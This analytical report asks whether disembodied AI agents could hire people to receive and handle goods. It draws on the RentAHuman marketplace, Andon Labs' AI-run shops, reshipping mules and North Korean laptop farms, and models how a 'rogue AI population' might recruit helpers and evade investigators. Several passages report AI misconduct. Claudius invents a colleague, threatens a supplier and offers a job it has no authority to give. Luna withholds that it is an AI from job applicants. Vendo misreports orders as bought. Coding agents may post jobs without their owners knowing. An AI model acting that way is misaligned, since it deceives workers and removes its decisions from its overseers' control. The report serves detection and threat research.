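Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every publicly visible listing on 20 February. They found 303, all posted since 5 February. One listing can hire many people, so a request for 500 people to follow a social media account counts as one listing with 500 places. Together the listings offered 12,049 places.

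The median price was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings paid under $10. Workers could do 91.7% of the tasks remotely. The largest listings were for social media follows, and others were for opening online accounts or making phone calls. Some of this work was fraudulent, and the site appeared to have no moderation. The data therefore show more about low-paid online work than about handling goods.

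Listings drew a median of 29 applicants, but customers had filled only 295 of the 12,049 places. Nine listings, mostly for social media campaigns, accounted for 194 of those. Of the 37 listings marked "completed", 35 had no worker on record, because customers can close a listing without hiring anyone.

Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that many customers take the work and never pay. One of the two applied for a job following an Instagram page, did it and sent a screenshot as proof. The customer never accepted the application or paid. A single trial can't show how often this happens, and some of the 35 customers may just have been trying out a new website.

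### Whether an AI posted the job

Customers posted 99 of the 303 listings through channels meant for software. Of these, 52 came through the site's application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests, and 47 came through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI systems to outside tools. The remaining 204 listings came through the ordinary website.

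The site's server appears to record the channel from the way the customer logs in, so a customer probably can't fake it. But the channel doesn't show who decided to post the job. A person can write a short script that posts 20 jobs through the API, or ask an AI assistant to draft a listing and approve every word. An AI agent can also use the website through a browser, which makes its listing look like a person's. Mehta and Deshkumar call their 32.7% a lower bound, which is reasonable for automated posts, but the share posted by autonomous AI could be lower or higher.

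The study also looked for other signs of automation. The median gap between posts was four minutes on the software channels and 34 minutes on the website. One account posted 20 jobs under three display names, one of them "Claude", with a median gap of 28 seconds. Some listings told workers to submit results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer. A person checking these listings would probably have noticed the mistake, which suggests that software posted them unchecked.

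A simple script with no AI could also produce all of this. To show that an agent had acted autonomously, researchers would need to see what its owner had told it to do.

The workers also couldn't tell whether a particular job came from an AI. The site's customer type field was set to "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from the software channels. The applicants had joined a site that advertises AI customers, so they presumably didn't mind the idea of working for one.

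### Figures that don't agree

Several of the paper's figures contradict each other.

| Subject | What the paper gives | What its other figures imply |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 50,953 in the text, 29,953 in a table | The table's three channels add up to 29,953, which also fits its rate of applications per view |
| Places filled | 0.8% in a table; 97.4% of listings in the text | 295 of 12,049 places is 2.4%; the 97.4% comes from dividing 295 places by 303 listings |
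| On-site tasks | 14, or 8.3% | 14 is 4.6% of 303 listings, or 8.3% of the 168 still open |
| Abusive listings | 35 across six categories | The test of screening rules counts 51 |

The larger application figure is probably a typing error. Even the smaller figure means about 100 applications for every place filled, so the main pattern holds either way. The on-site figure is harder to correct. If 91.7% of all the listings allowed remote work, about 25 did not, which doesn't match the figure of 14. Whichever is right, the study contains very few jobs like installing a weather sensor.

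### A parcel at the post office

Wilkins, in *New Site Lets AI Rent Human Bodies*, describes a listing that offered $40 to collect a package from a post office in downtown San Francisco, which is almost exactly the help an AI without a body needs. The listing drew 30 applications, but two days later nobody had done the job.

The applications suggest that people were willing to do the job. It stalled after they applied but before anyone collected the parcel. The customer may never have read the applications, may have lost interest or may not have trusted any of the applicants. Escrow protects the fee but not the parcel, which the collector could keep.

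The parcel may also have been an obstacle. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* quotes what seems to be the same listing, which describes the package as "registered". Post offices take more care over who signs for registered mail, so a stranger might have needed identification and the addressee's written permission. Using a parcel locker that opens with a code would have removed that requirement, which offering $80 couldn't do.

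Also, post offices commonly hold an unclaimed item for longer than two days, so somebody may have collected it after Wilkins wrote.

Two other requests involved carrying things. An account called "Clawdia", connected through MCP, requested somebody to meet a man at the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Mehta and Deshkumar call this a complete route from software to the physical world, but they don't report that anyone brought the drink. Semafor reports a successful case, in which an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

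The beer delivery shows that an agent can get goods carried to a place where people are waiting for them, but not how often this works. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on AI agents, likewise argues that one completed task can show that something is feasible but gives little evidence of its reliability. The review found better evidence that agents had gained new ways to act than that they could reliably finish jobs or recover from mistakes.

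### RentAHuman after the launch

Early visitors found many more workers than jobs. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reports the site's own count of more than 81,000 workers and around 80 active agents, or about 1,000 workers per agent. When the site claimed 73,000 workers, Wilkins could see only 83 profiles. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports no earnings from the site.

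Mehta and Deshkumar found that the site's headline total of 12,049 "bounties" matched the number of places for workers in their 303 listings. Semafor repeated a count of more than 11,000 job ads, which was probably also a count of places. One ad paid $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington.

RentAHuman reported 539,000 workers within two weeks of its launch. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* gives a later figure of more than 776,000 sign-ups, also by the site's own count. The site now advertises more than 787,000 profiles and suggests "collect a package" as a task. About two-thirds of those people therefore joined in the first two weeks, when the site was in the news. Having a profile doesn't mean that someone is available for work. A lawyer writing in JURIST signed up from Iran out of curiosity, and the site told him that he couldn't take jobs there.

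He also found that payments now ran through ordinary cards and bank transfers, whereas early reports had described cryptocurrency. This makes it easier for most people to get paid, but it could make hiring harder for a rogue AI population, because banks normally identify the person or company that holds an account or card.

The startup investor Y Combinator backed RentAHuman in spring 2026, and its *RentAHuman* page lists a team of three. The company says it has collected data for AI and robotics firms and run experiments such as an AI-managed laundromat. A laundromat would be a good test because somebody has to be there when machines break down or customers lose clothes. But the page doesn't include the laundromat's results or how often people had to step in. The data-collection customers are companies, so much of the site's later business may not depend on agents hiring people on their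 own initiative.

None of these accounts gives the number of physical jobs people have finished for AI agents, which would be much more useful than the number of profiles.

### Project Vend

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack.

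Claudius didn't have to find workers, because its instructions said that people at Andon Labs would restock and inspect the shop for an hourly fee. According to Anthropic, Claudius's email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. The experiment therefore couldn't show how an outside supplier or worker would respond.

The shop lost money even with this help. Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but it sold metal cubes for less than they cost and for a while told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

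On 31 March, Claudius hallucinated a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Until then, its lack of a body had caused the shop little trouble.

The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went much better, and weeks with a loss became rare. It used Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and expanded to New York and London. The agent could now look up what it had paid for each item and check delivery times in a web browser. It also had to follow a procedure before quoting a price.

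The newer models may explain part of the improvement, but the tools and procedures also changed, and the staff grew tired of pressing for discounts. People still delivered the goods and filled the shelves. The agent could not pay suppliers itself, so a person had to approve each purchase. Staff also had to intervene in awkward deals, such as a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which American law forbids.

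Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in their newsroom. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that the machine's AI agent started with $1,000 and could place orders of up to $80 each. Within days the reporters talked it into cutting every price to zero and buying a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, all of which it gave away. The agent had no difficulty getting goods to people, but it ended more than $1,000 in debt.

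### Andon Market

Andon Market, the shop that bought 1,000 toilet seat covers, opened in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. It is a better test than Project Vend because the agent had to find its own workers. According to blooloop's *Andon Market*, Andon Labs gave the agent, Luna, a company credit card, a phone number, an email account, internet access and a view through the security cameras. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a faster Google model for speech.

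Luna found painters through the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone and paid them when they finished. It also hired a contractor to build furniture and put up shelves. Ordinary tradespeople did this on-site work without a special marketplace for AI customers.

Luna then advertised for staff on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist, interviewed applicants with its camera off, and hired two full-time workers. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* report, gives their pay as $22 to $24 an hour, without health insurance. Particle News' *AI Bot Luna Runs a San Francisco Store in Live Retail Experiment* lists receiving packages and stocking shelves among their duties. A worker like that could take in a weather sensor's parts for an agent.

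The mistakes were mostly about coordination. Luna tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while using a website's country menu, and booked an internet router delivery for early on a Sunday morning without checking whether anyone would be there. According to SFist's *New Boutique In SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run By AI* (2026), it also failed to schedule staff for opening day. In the last two cases, Luna lacked only a person on site, and it already had people it could have asked.

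Some of these problems lasted into the summer. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder before it acted.

The shop has also struggled as a business. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, put its early losses at about $13,000. Luna estimated that it needed to make about $500 a day to break even. That would roughly cover the monthly rent of $7,500 and the two workers' wages, but leave nothing for stock. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cites a local newspaper's September report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

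The shop's losses are weak evidence about whether people will work for an AI, because workers can neatly shelve candles that nobody wants. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop other than marketing Andon Labs. The company gains from publicity, which is a reason to be careful with its claims about how independent the agent is. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, the agent claims to make most of its daily decisions without human input and to ask a human "Board" when its tools break or it lacks an ability. Somebody had asked for logs that would separate the decisions it made alone from those that involved humans, and these would be better evidence of its independence than the post.

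Andon Labs has since opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas started a "Hall of Shame" shelf for its strangest purchases.

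The helpers in Stockholm caught the AI's mistakes because they were in the kitchen and wanted the café to work, whereas Elkus worried that foolish or dishonest helpers would ruin an AI's plans. A person hired for one afternoon has less reason to point out that the weather sensor's bracket looks too small.

### What Andon Labs and Anthropic supplied

In all of these shops, people provided much more than hands.

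| Need | Project Vend | Andon Market |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Anthropic's offices | Andon Labs signed the three-year lease |
| Legal employer | Andon Labs and Anthropic, for their own staff | Andon Labs, for both shop workers |
| Money | A starting balance; in phase two, people approved purchases | $100,000 and a payment card |
| Permits | None reported | Andon Labs obtained them |
| Physical work | Staff of the two companies | Two employees and hired tradespeople |
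| Help with mistakes | Staff corrected the agent and undid bad deals | Andon Labs handled personnel matters, such as pay for cancelled shifts |

Luna once claimed to have signed the lease, but the signing legally required a human notary. Andon Labs guarantees the workers' wages and gives them full legal protection, so if they aren't paid for work Luna assigned, they can complain to the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the Stockholm café passed a labour inspection, which also required a company that inspectors could hold responsible.

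These experiments give good evidence that people will work under an AI manager when a company backs it. They don't show what people would do without one. A rogue AI population could try to recreate the arrangement with a willing human ally or a company of its own, and the workers might not notice the difference as long as they were paid. To do so, it would have to solve the problem that Andon Labs solved for Luna before the shop opened.

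### Weak agents, a thin market or distrust

The failures have at least three possible causes, and some would disappear sooner than others.

The agents' own weaknesses caused most of the problems in the shops. Claudius, Luna and Mona all had people who would carry things for them, but still bought the wrong goods or forgot who was working. Another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, had to buy supplies for a conference while about 25 journalists at *Fortune* sent it requests. Lichtenberg reports that it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before, though the goods arrived just in time.

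Such failures should become less common as models improve. Project Vend's second phase is some evidence of this, although it also used better tools and procedures, so it is hard to say how much the models contributed. In KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson says that the company will replace Luna's model as better ones come out, and that a profit is feasible over the length of the lease. If he is right, a barrier caused by weak agents may last only a few years.

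RentAHuman was a thin market, one where too few buyers and sellers meet for trades to happen reliably, mainly because it lacked customers. That is a problem for workers looking for jobs, but much less of one for an agent looking to hire them. For example, thirty people applied to collect the San Francisco parcel.

An agent looking for a roofer in a small town might have the opposite problem, since 787,000 profiles spread over more than 100 countries could include nobody nearby. It could still use the sites where people already look for tradespeople, as Luna did. I think a thin market is therefore the least durable of the three explanations, because many physical jobs have an established market.

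Distrust is harder to measure. The applications to RentAHuman suggest that many people are happy to work for an AI, at least in principle, but applying takes little effort and people who dislike the idea wouldn't have joined. At Andon Market, Luna chose not to tell job applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. One applicant asked why the camera was off, and Luna replied that it had no face. Andon Labs employed the two people who took the jobs, so they weren't relying on Luna's promises.

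Workers may become more suspicious with experience. Someone who has worked two days for nothing has good reason to avoid the next anonymous customer, whether or not it is an AI. An agent could win such workers back by paying in advance, but it would then attract some people who take the money and do nothing. Krook argues that helpers may be the only people a court can punish, which gives workers another reason to ask who the customer is. A customer who can't go to court may also hesitate to let a stranger collect a valuable parcel.

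Better models would help with only some of this. A more capable agent can write clearer instructions, build up good reviews and answer a worker's questions, but it still can't be sued. If people distrust AI agents mainly because there is no one to hold responsible, that distrust could last as long as the law treats agents as it does now, though mostly for agents with no company behind them.

The problems so far seem to have come mainly from weak agents in the shops and, at RentAHuman, from a badly functioning website. There is little evidence that people refuse to work for an AI. But the experiments tested distrust least, because Andon Labs removed most of the reasons for it.

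### Agents acting without permission

The marketplace study and the accounts of the Andon Labs shops don't describe any AI agent that took delivery of goods without its owner's permission. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because none of them was designed to find such cases. A proper search would have to cover AI companies' incident reports, court records and the internal data of delivery and job platforms.

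In the closest case from Project Vend, an employee reported shoplifting, and Claudius asked them to act as its security officer and began negotiating a wage of $10 an hour. It backed down after another employee said that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius had overstepped its authority because it was overeager, and it was dealing with a colleague who could tell someone else.

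On RentAHuman, an account called "Cursor Agent" posted seven jobs, apparently from inside a program for writing code. The jobs were for software and design work, and none involved goods. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that a coding assistant could post jobs like these without the developer knowing. But they say they have only "partially observed" AI agents acting against their owners' wishes, and they can't rule out that a person was behind these posts.

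If an AI agent used a person to collect a parcel, the case could easily go unnoticed. The person would see a name, an address and a payment, just as they would if the customer were a human running a fraud. Investigators would have to trace the order back to the account that placed it, as they do when they find a reshipping mule (someone recruited, often by deception, to receive parcels at home and send them on). They would then need the agent's logs to find out whether anybody had told it to place the order.

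### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could settle much of this by paying for a few hundred small jobs. In each one, a worker would collect a parcel from a locker, open it, put a battery into the weather sensor inside, hang the sensor outdoors for a day and post it back. The sensor's readings would show whether the worker had done the job.

The researchers would vary four things at random:

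1. An AI agent or an experienced person manages the job. A large difference between them would point to weak agents.
2. The listing appears on RentAHuman or on an established site for odd jobs. A difference here would point to the market.
3. The listing states that an AI is involved or doesn't mention it. A drop in applications or finished jobs would point to distrust of AI. For the statement to be true when a person manages the job, an AI could draft the messages for that person to correct.
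4. The listing names a company that guarantees payment or leaves it out. This would show how much of the workers' trust in Andon Market came from Andon Labs. The researchers should pay everyone in either case.

Each job would have one setting for each of the four, so the same jobs could answer all four questions. Suppose that workers finish 90% of jobs under one setting and 80% under the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about

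n = 7.84 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

jobs in each group, or roughly 400 in total. At $40 a job, the wages would come to about $16,000, which is less than three months' rent for Andon Market.

The researchers should record where each job stops, because a listing that gets no applicants, an applicant nobody chooses and a parcel nobody opens need different fixes. They should also repeat the experiment when a much better model comes out. If the gap between the AI and the human manager closes but naming a company still has the same effect, the remaining barrier is that there is nobody to hold responsible.

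## What happened when people took delivery at a distance

Criminals have long used strangers to receive goods for them, and court records and a few studies show how these arrangements turned out over months or years. The organisers are in much the same position as an AI without a body. They recruit people online to sign for parcels in another country, send them instructions, and pay them or promise to.

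But human organisers have several advantages over an AI agent. They can fly out to meet a partner, and they often knew some of their associates beforehand. Their goods also go to someone who wants them and will come to collect them. An agent that ordered a weather sensor would also have to find such a person. An agent does have the advantage that police can't arrest it.

These crimes are also easier to notice than ordinary shopping. When a thief uses somebody's credit card, the owner complains to the bank, but nobody has that reason to complain when an agent buys a circuit board with money it earned. An agent buying harmless goods may therefore go unnoticed for longer than the thieves in these cases did.

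### Reshipping mules

*Drops for Stuff* (2015), by Hao, Borgolte and colleagues, was the first large study of reshipping mules. They worked with the FBI and the US Postal Inspection Service to obtain logs, messages and shipping labels from seven websites that ran reshipping scams between 2010 and 2015.

The operator of each website recruited the mules, usually by advertising part-time work from home. Other criminals rented the mules from the operator and used stolen card details to buy goods, which they resold abroad. The mules opened the parcels, photographed and repacked the contents, and posted them on. Operators charged either a flat $50 to $70 a parcel or up to half the item's value, far more than a mail forwarder charges for roughly the same work.

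The busiest site handled 5,996 parcels in nine months, more than 20 a day, for 108 customers through 881 mules. Hao and colleagues estimate that goods worth over $7.3 million a year passed through it, compared with $1.8 million for the site with the lowest estimate.

To estimate the size of the whole business, they used a method that ecologists use to count animals. An ecologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back and later catches a second batch. The fewer marked fish there are in the second batch, the more fish the lake must contain. Hao and colleagues did this with the owners of stolen cards. Over seven months, 761 victims appeared in one site's logs and 3,569 in another's, and three people appeared in both:

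N = (761 × 3,569) / 3 ≈ 905,000

Scaled up to a full year, that is about 1.55 million victims and, at an average loss of $1,157 each, $1.8 billion in losses.

This total rests on just three matches. Two matches would have given $2.7 billion, and four would have given $1.3 billion. A standard 95% interval for a count of three gives totals from about $0.6 billion to almost $9 billion. The method also assumes that both sites drew their victims at random from the same pool. If their customers got stolen cards from different dealers, fewer names would overlap and the estimate would be too high. The figures for single sites are more reliable because they come largely from the operators' own records. There seems to be no newer official total for reshipping.

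A mule usually lasted about 30 days after the first parcel. Operators promised a monthly wage, $2,500 at one site, and stopped replying when it was due. The police seem to have had little to do with how long mules lasted. Hao and colleagues found no message showing that any mule was ever paid. Mules handled between five and 15 parcels on average, depending on the site, so operators had to keep recruiting. The busiest site used nearly 100 new mules a month.

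Some mules stole the parcels. The operator might then offer the customer free shipping on the next one or up to 15% of the item's value, but the customer got nothing if the authorities intercepted the parcel. These operators treated dishonest helpers as a routine business expense, whereas Elkus worried that they would ruin an AI's plans. Hao and colleagues don't report what share of parcels went missing, a figure that would be very useful for judging an AI agent's chances.

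Shops bore much of the loss. They usually had to refund the cardholder after the goods had gone, and could also owe a fee of up to $100. The mules lost their wages, and because they had sent the operator copies of their identity documents, some risked identity theft as well as a police investigation.

Hao and colleagues thought the best time to intervene was after the mule had posted the goods but before they left the country. They proposed that delivery firms look for three kinds of pattern:

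- Somebody abroad follows a parcel's progress online more closely than the sender or the recipient does.
- One account pays for labels used by many unrelated senders.
- Many senders post parcels to the same few places. On each of the three sites with usable labels, at least 85% of the labels were for Moscow and its surroundings.

They didn't test these ideas, so it is unclear how many innocent parcels the checks would flag. The destination pattern would also be less useful for detecting an AI agent that sends 40 weather sensors to 40 different roofs, although one account might still pay for all the labels.

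### Parcels sent to empty houses

Some buyers of illegal goods have parcels left at vacant homes instead of using a mule. Criminologists describe the practice in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public.

The criminologists found the deliveries through photographs of parcels, which sellers on the messaging app Telegram post to show that they deliver what they promise. They collected tracking numbers from photographs posted by the administrator of one market for prescription drugs, covering 20 April to 23 May 2023, and looked up each property. Of the 650 deliveries, 72% went to homes listed for sale, and the rest went to homes that were empty for other reasons. Parcels sent to listed homes arrived an average of nine days after the listing.

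Five weeks of data from one market can't show how common the practice is. The sellers also chose which parcels to photograph and had no reason to advertise their failures. Still, 650 deliveries in 34 days is about 19 a day, close to the traffic of the busiest reshipping site.

According to the criminologists, the buyer or a middleman picks up the parcel from the doorstep. An AI agent would therefore need a person to collect it, as with a parcel locker, and a neighbour could take the parcel first. Using an empty house avoids the identity checks that come with a rented address, but the collector has to walk up to somebody else's front door. The criminologists advise owners to install cameras and employ property managers.

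They hadn't heard of anyone convicted of using empty houses in this way. Perhaps few people get caught, or perhaps prosecutors charge them with the underlying drug offence or fraud and give the address little attention. The deliveries did leave a trail, since outsiders could reconstruct 650 of them from photographs. But the sellers published those photographs to win customers, and an agent ordering a weather sensor would have no reason to publish any.

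### Employers' laptops in American homes

The best-documented recent cases involve North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's names to earn money for their government. When an American company hires one of them, it mails a laptop to the address the worker gave. A paid host in the United States receives the laptop and keeps it running so that the worker appears to be there. Prosecutors call a home used this way a "laptop farm".

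Christina Chapman ran one of the largest laptop farms from her home in Arizona. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), she helped workers get jobs at 309 American companies, and investigators seized more than 90 laptops from her home in October 2023. She had also sent 49 devices abroad, several to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. The scheme lasted from 2020 to 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Arizona woman to serve 8 years for identity theft scheme* (2025).

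The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026) describes how Kejia Wang of New Jersey managed at least five hosts, who together kept hundreds of computers at their homes. In October 2024, federal agents searched eight places in three states and recovered more than 70 laptops and other devices.

Other hosts worked on a smaller scale. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* (2026) covers the separate cases of Matthew Knoot in Nashville and Erick Prince in New York, who received laptops from nearly 70 companies between them. The department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* (2026) covers three men, including a serving American soldier, who let overseas workers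 use their names.

The table compares these cases. The figure for Chapman's pay comes from Fortune (2025), which reports that the court ordered her to hand over the amount she had charged for her help. The percentages are approximate.

| Hosts | Period | American companies | Revenue | Paid to helpers in the US | Helpers' share | Prison terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 2020–2023 | 309 | Over $17 million | $176,850 | 1% | 102 months |
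| Wang's group | About 2021 to October 2024 | Over 100 | Over $5 million | Nearly $700,000 for six people | 14% | 108 and 92 months for two of the six |
| Prince | June 2020 to August 2024 | Over 64 | $943,069 | $89,000 | 9% | 18 months |
| Knoot | July 2022 to August 2023 | At least 4 | Over $250,000 | $15,100 | 6% | 18 months |
| The three men | Not given | Not given | $1.28 million | At least $59,347 | 5% | 12 months for the soldier |

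Knoot's part ended when the FBI searched his home, and searches also produced the laptops in the Chapman and Wang cases, but the official releases don't explain what led investigators to those addresses. If an employer's security team noticed something odd about its own laptop, the case has little bearing on a weather sensor, because a shop doesn't monitor a bracket after selling it. If a neighbour or delivery driver reported a house that was receiving too many boxes, an AI agent's helpers could attract attention in the same way.

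Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, was closer to an AI agent's position than the American hosts were, because he helped to run laptop farms in a country where he didn't live. According to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme* (2026), he helped to run at least three and paid people in Virginia, Tennessee and California to host computers. He also ran a website that supplied overseas workers with as many as 871 identities belonging to other people. American authorities seized the website in May 2024. Polish police arrested him, and an American court sentenced him to 60 months in prison.

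The cases have continued into the autumn of 2026. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, reports that agents raided more than 40 homes in Texas in September and seized 187 laptops and other devices. In October the Justice Department announced the arrest of two Americans, whom it accuses of helping North Korean workers steal identities and get jobs by fraud (The Straits Times, *DOJ arrests two, seizes 187 devices in North Korean laptop farm crackdown*, 2026). Prosecutors have yet to prove their allegation that the two hosted laptops between 2019 and 2026, which would be longer than any case in the table.

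### Pay, turnover and scale

Laptop hosts lasted far longer than reshipping mules, probably because they were paid. Knoot earned about $1,200 a month and stayed for 13 months, and Prince earned about $1,800 a month and stayed for around four years. The mules' 30 days show how long people will work for a wage that is only promised, so they aren't a good guide to how long an agent that paid on time could keep its helpers.

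Helpers also received only 1% to 14% of the revenue they helped bring in, even though some ended up in prison. Holding boxes of weather-sensor parts is legal, so the risk of prison wouldn't put people off. But a sensor doesn't bring in a monthly salary as a laptop did, so the agent would need another source of income to pay a helper for long.

Helpers with no special skills could manage large numbers of goods because every job was nearly the same. Chapman kept more than 90 laptops in one house. In the Texas raids, there were fewer than five devices per home, so organisers could also spread the work across many homes. Mules repacked boxes and hosts set up computers, but nobody in these cases built or repaired a product at an organiser's direction. The cases are therefore strong evidence about receiving goods in large numbers but only weak evidence about handling them.

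The FBI reports that North Korean workers now pay Americans for a wider range of services, including shipping packages and appearing on camera. The workers look for people under financial stress. According to the FBI notice that Greig quotes, the workers have also hired people in the United States to intimidate laptop hosts and companies in person. These cases suggest that a disembodied agent could pay one person to threaten another, even though it has no prison block in which to punish disloyal helpers. It would then have to trust the person making the threats, and the victim would have a good reason to call the police.

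### Whom investigators reach

Investigators can trace a parcel to the person who took it in, and a host's home can contain a great deal of evidence. Chapman kept notes showing which company and stolen identity went with each laptop. The reshipping websites recorded the customer, the mule, the cardholder and both tracking numbers for many parcels, so anyone who obtained the database could follow the goods from shop to buyer.

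Reaching the organisers is harder. When a court sentenced the two Wangs, the eight other people charged in the case were still at large. Two North Koreans charged alongside Prince are also fugitives. Human organisers make mistakes that an AI agent can't, such as travelling to a country whose police will arrest them. Kejia Wang went to China twice in 2023 to meet people about the scheme, including a former classmate.

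Investigators couldn't arrest an AI agent, but they could shut down its accounts. In the Wang case, investigators had seized 17 web domains and 29 financial accounts by June 2025. A human organiser who loses these still has friends, cash and a telephone, but a disembodied agent could lose every means of directing its helpers unless it had spare accounts or other copies of it could take over.

A host is no longer useful once the FBI has searched their home, but the wider network can survive. In 2025, federal agents raided nearly 30 laptop farms used by North Korean IT workers across 16 states, and a year later they raided more than 40 homes in Texas. Researchers expect the Texas raids to disrupt the workers only briefly, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*. A rogue AI population with many helpers might recover in the same way, although the North Koreans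 have government backing and years of practice.

### The cases nobody caught

Almost everything known about laptop farms comes from people who were caught. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported when Chapman was sentenced that neither security companies nor law enforcement had said how many farms they thought existed. Without an estimate, nobody can work out what share of hosts the authorities find.

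An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose police catch eight hosts who had each been active for 25 months. Together they worked for 200 months, so police seem to catch 4% of active hosts each month. But if another 92 hosts worked for just as long without being caught, the total is 2,500 months and the true rate is 0.32% a month.

The durations in known cases may also be misleading. Recent cases look short because police can't have taken very long to catch a host who started in 2025. But schemes that run for years build up more evidence and may be more likely to end in a prosecution, which would make the known cases look long. Investigators may also watch a house for months before they search it, so a search can come long after somebody noticed the scheme.

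The reshipping study avoids part of this problem because it uses the operators' own records, which include mules whom the police never found. But the researchers could only study websites whose records they could get, so the sample leaves out any site that kept its data secure. Three of the seven sites in the sample had already been shut down.

### Measuring how long an arrangement lasts

Seized records would be the best place to start. If investigators obtained an organiser's full list of helpers, they could note when each one began, when they stopped and why. Some would have quit, some would have lost contact with the organiser, and police would have found others. Statisticians can use all of these people, including those still working when the records end, by calculating the chance of remaining undetected one month at a time:

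S = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here n is the number of helpers active at the start of a month and d is the number investigators find that month. Suppose an organiser starts with 1,000 helpers. Investigators find ten in the first month and another 200 quit, leaving 790. If investigators find eight more in the second month, a helper's chance of going undetected through both months is 0.990 × 0.990, or about 98%. The calculation leaves out the 200 after they quit and doesn't treat them as either caught or permanently safe.

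Seized lists still leave out organisers who haven't been caught. Random checks would help fill that gap. Employers could pick remote workers at random and confirm in person who is using the laptop, and delivery firms could similarly check a random sample of addresses that receive many parcels for different people. The checks would have to be random because checking only suspicious cases would again find mostly careless people.

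Investigators should also publish what first alerted them, and when. A cardholder's complaint or an employer's security alert requires a victim, but a bank can question a payment, or a courier can notice too many boxes, without one. If nearly all investigations began with a victim, even a perfect detection rate for laptop farms would be a poor guide to the chance of detecting an agent that pays for its weather sensors and cheats nobody.

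## Whether robots can replace the hired person

Hired helpers can quit, keep the parcel or talk to investigators. A robot wouldn't do these things on its own initiative, so a rogue AI population would have good reason to want one that could unpack the weather sensor, assemble it and mount it on a roof. Robots already move large numbers of parcels through warehouses, but they are much worse at handling the contents.

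### From the courier to the workbench

To replace a hired person, a robot would have to take the parcel from a courier or locker, open packaging it had never seen, recognise the contents, assemble small parts and recover from its mistakes. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026), a paper for the research group Epoch AI, grades 14 robot tasks from early research to routine commercial use. The 14 don't include opening a parcel or emptying a locker, so the table uses the closest tasks. It also includes results from *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a test of household deliveries.

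| Task | Company demonstrations and claims | Independent tests and reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the parcel | Figure's humanoid sorted packages for an hour with a claimed 95% accuracy, about four times slower than a worker | Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots pick items and unload boxes with over 99% reliability |
| Opening packaging | Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a lockbox with a key | Rivière and Denain found no robot that could take a rubbish bag out of its bin or tie it shut |
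| Recognising the contents | Figure's robot tells plastic packages from cardboard boxes and handles them differently | In Butter-Bench, models identified the bag with butter in it in 0% to 80% of attempts |
| Assembling small parts | CATL, a battery maker, claims 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs | A robot in a research paper inserted four types of rigid connector without a failure, taking 27 seconds each |
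| Recovering from mistakes | DYNA Robotics' robot folded over 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help | In Butter-Bench, one model got lost while turning to look at the bags and gave up |

Taking a parcel is the easiest of these tasks. Amazon's Vulcan, a robotic arm, already picks items as varied as books and bags of sweets out of storage compartments. A parcel locker is also a set of compartments, but Vulcan is fixed in place and can't travel to a locker in the street.

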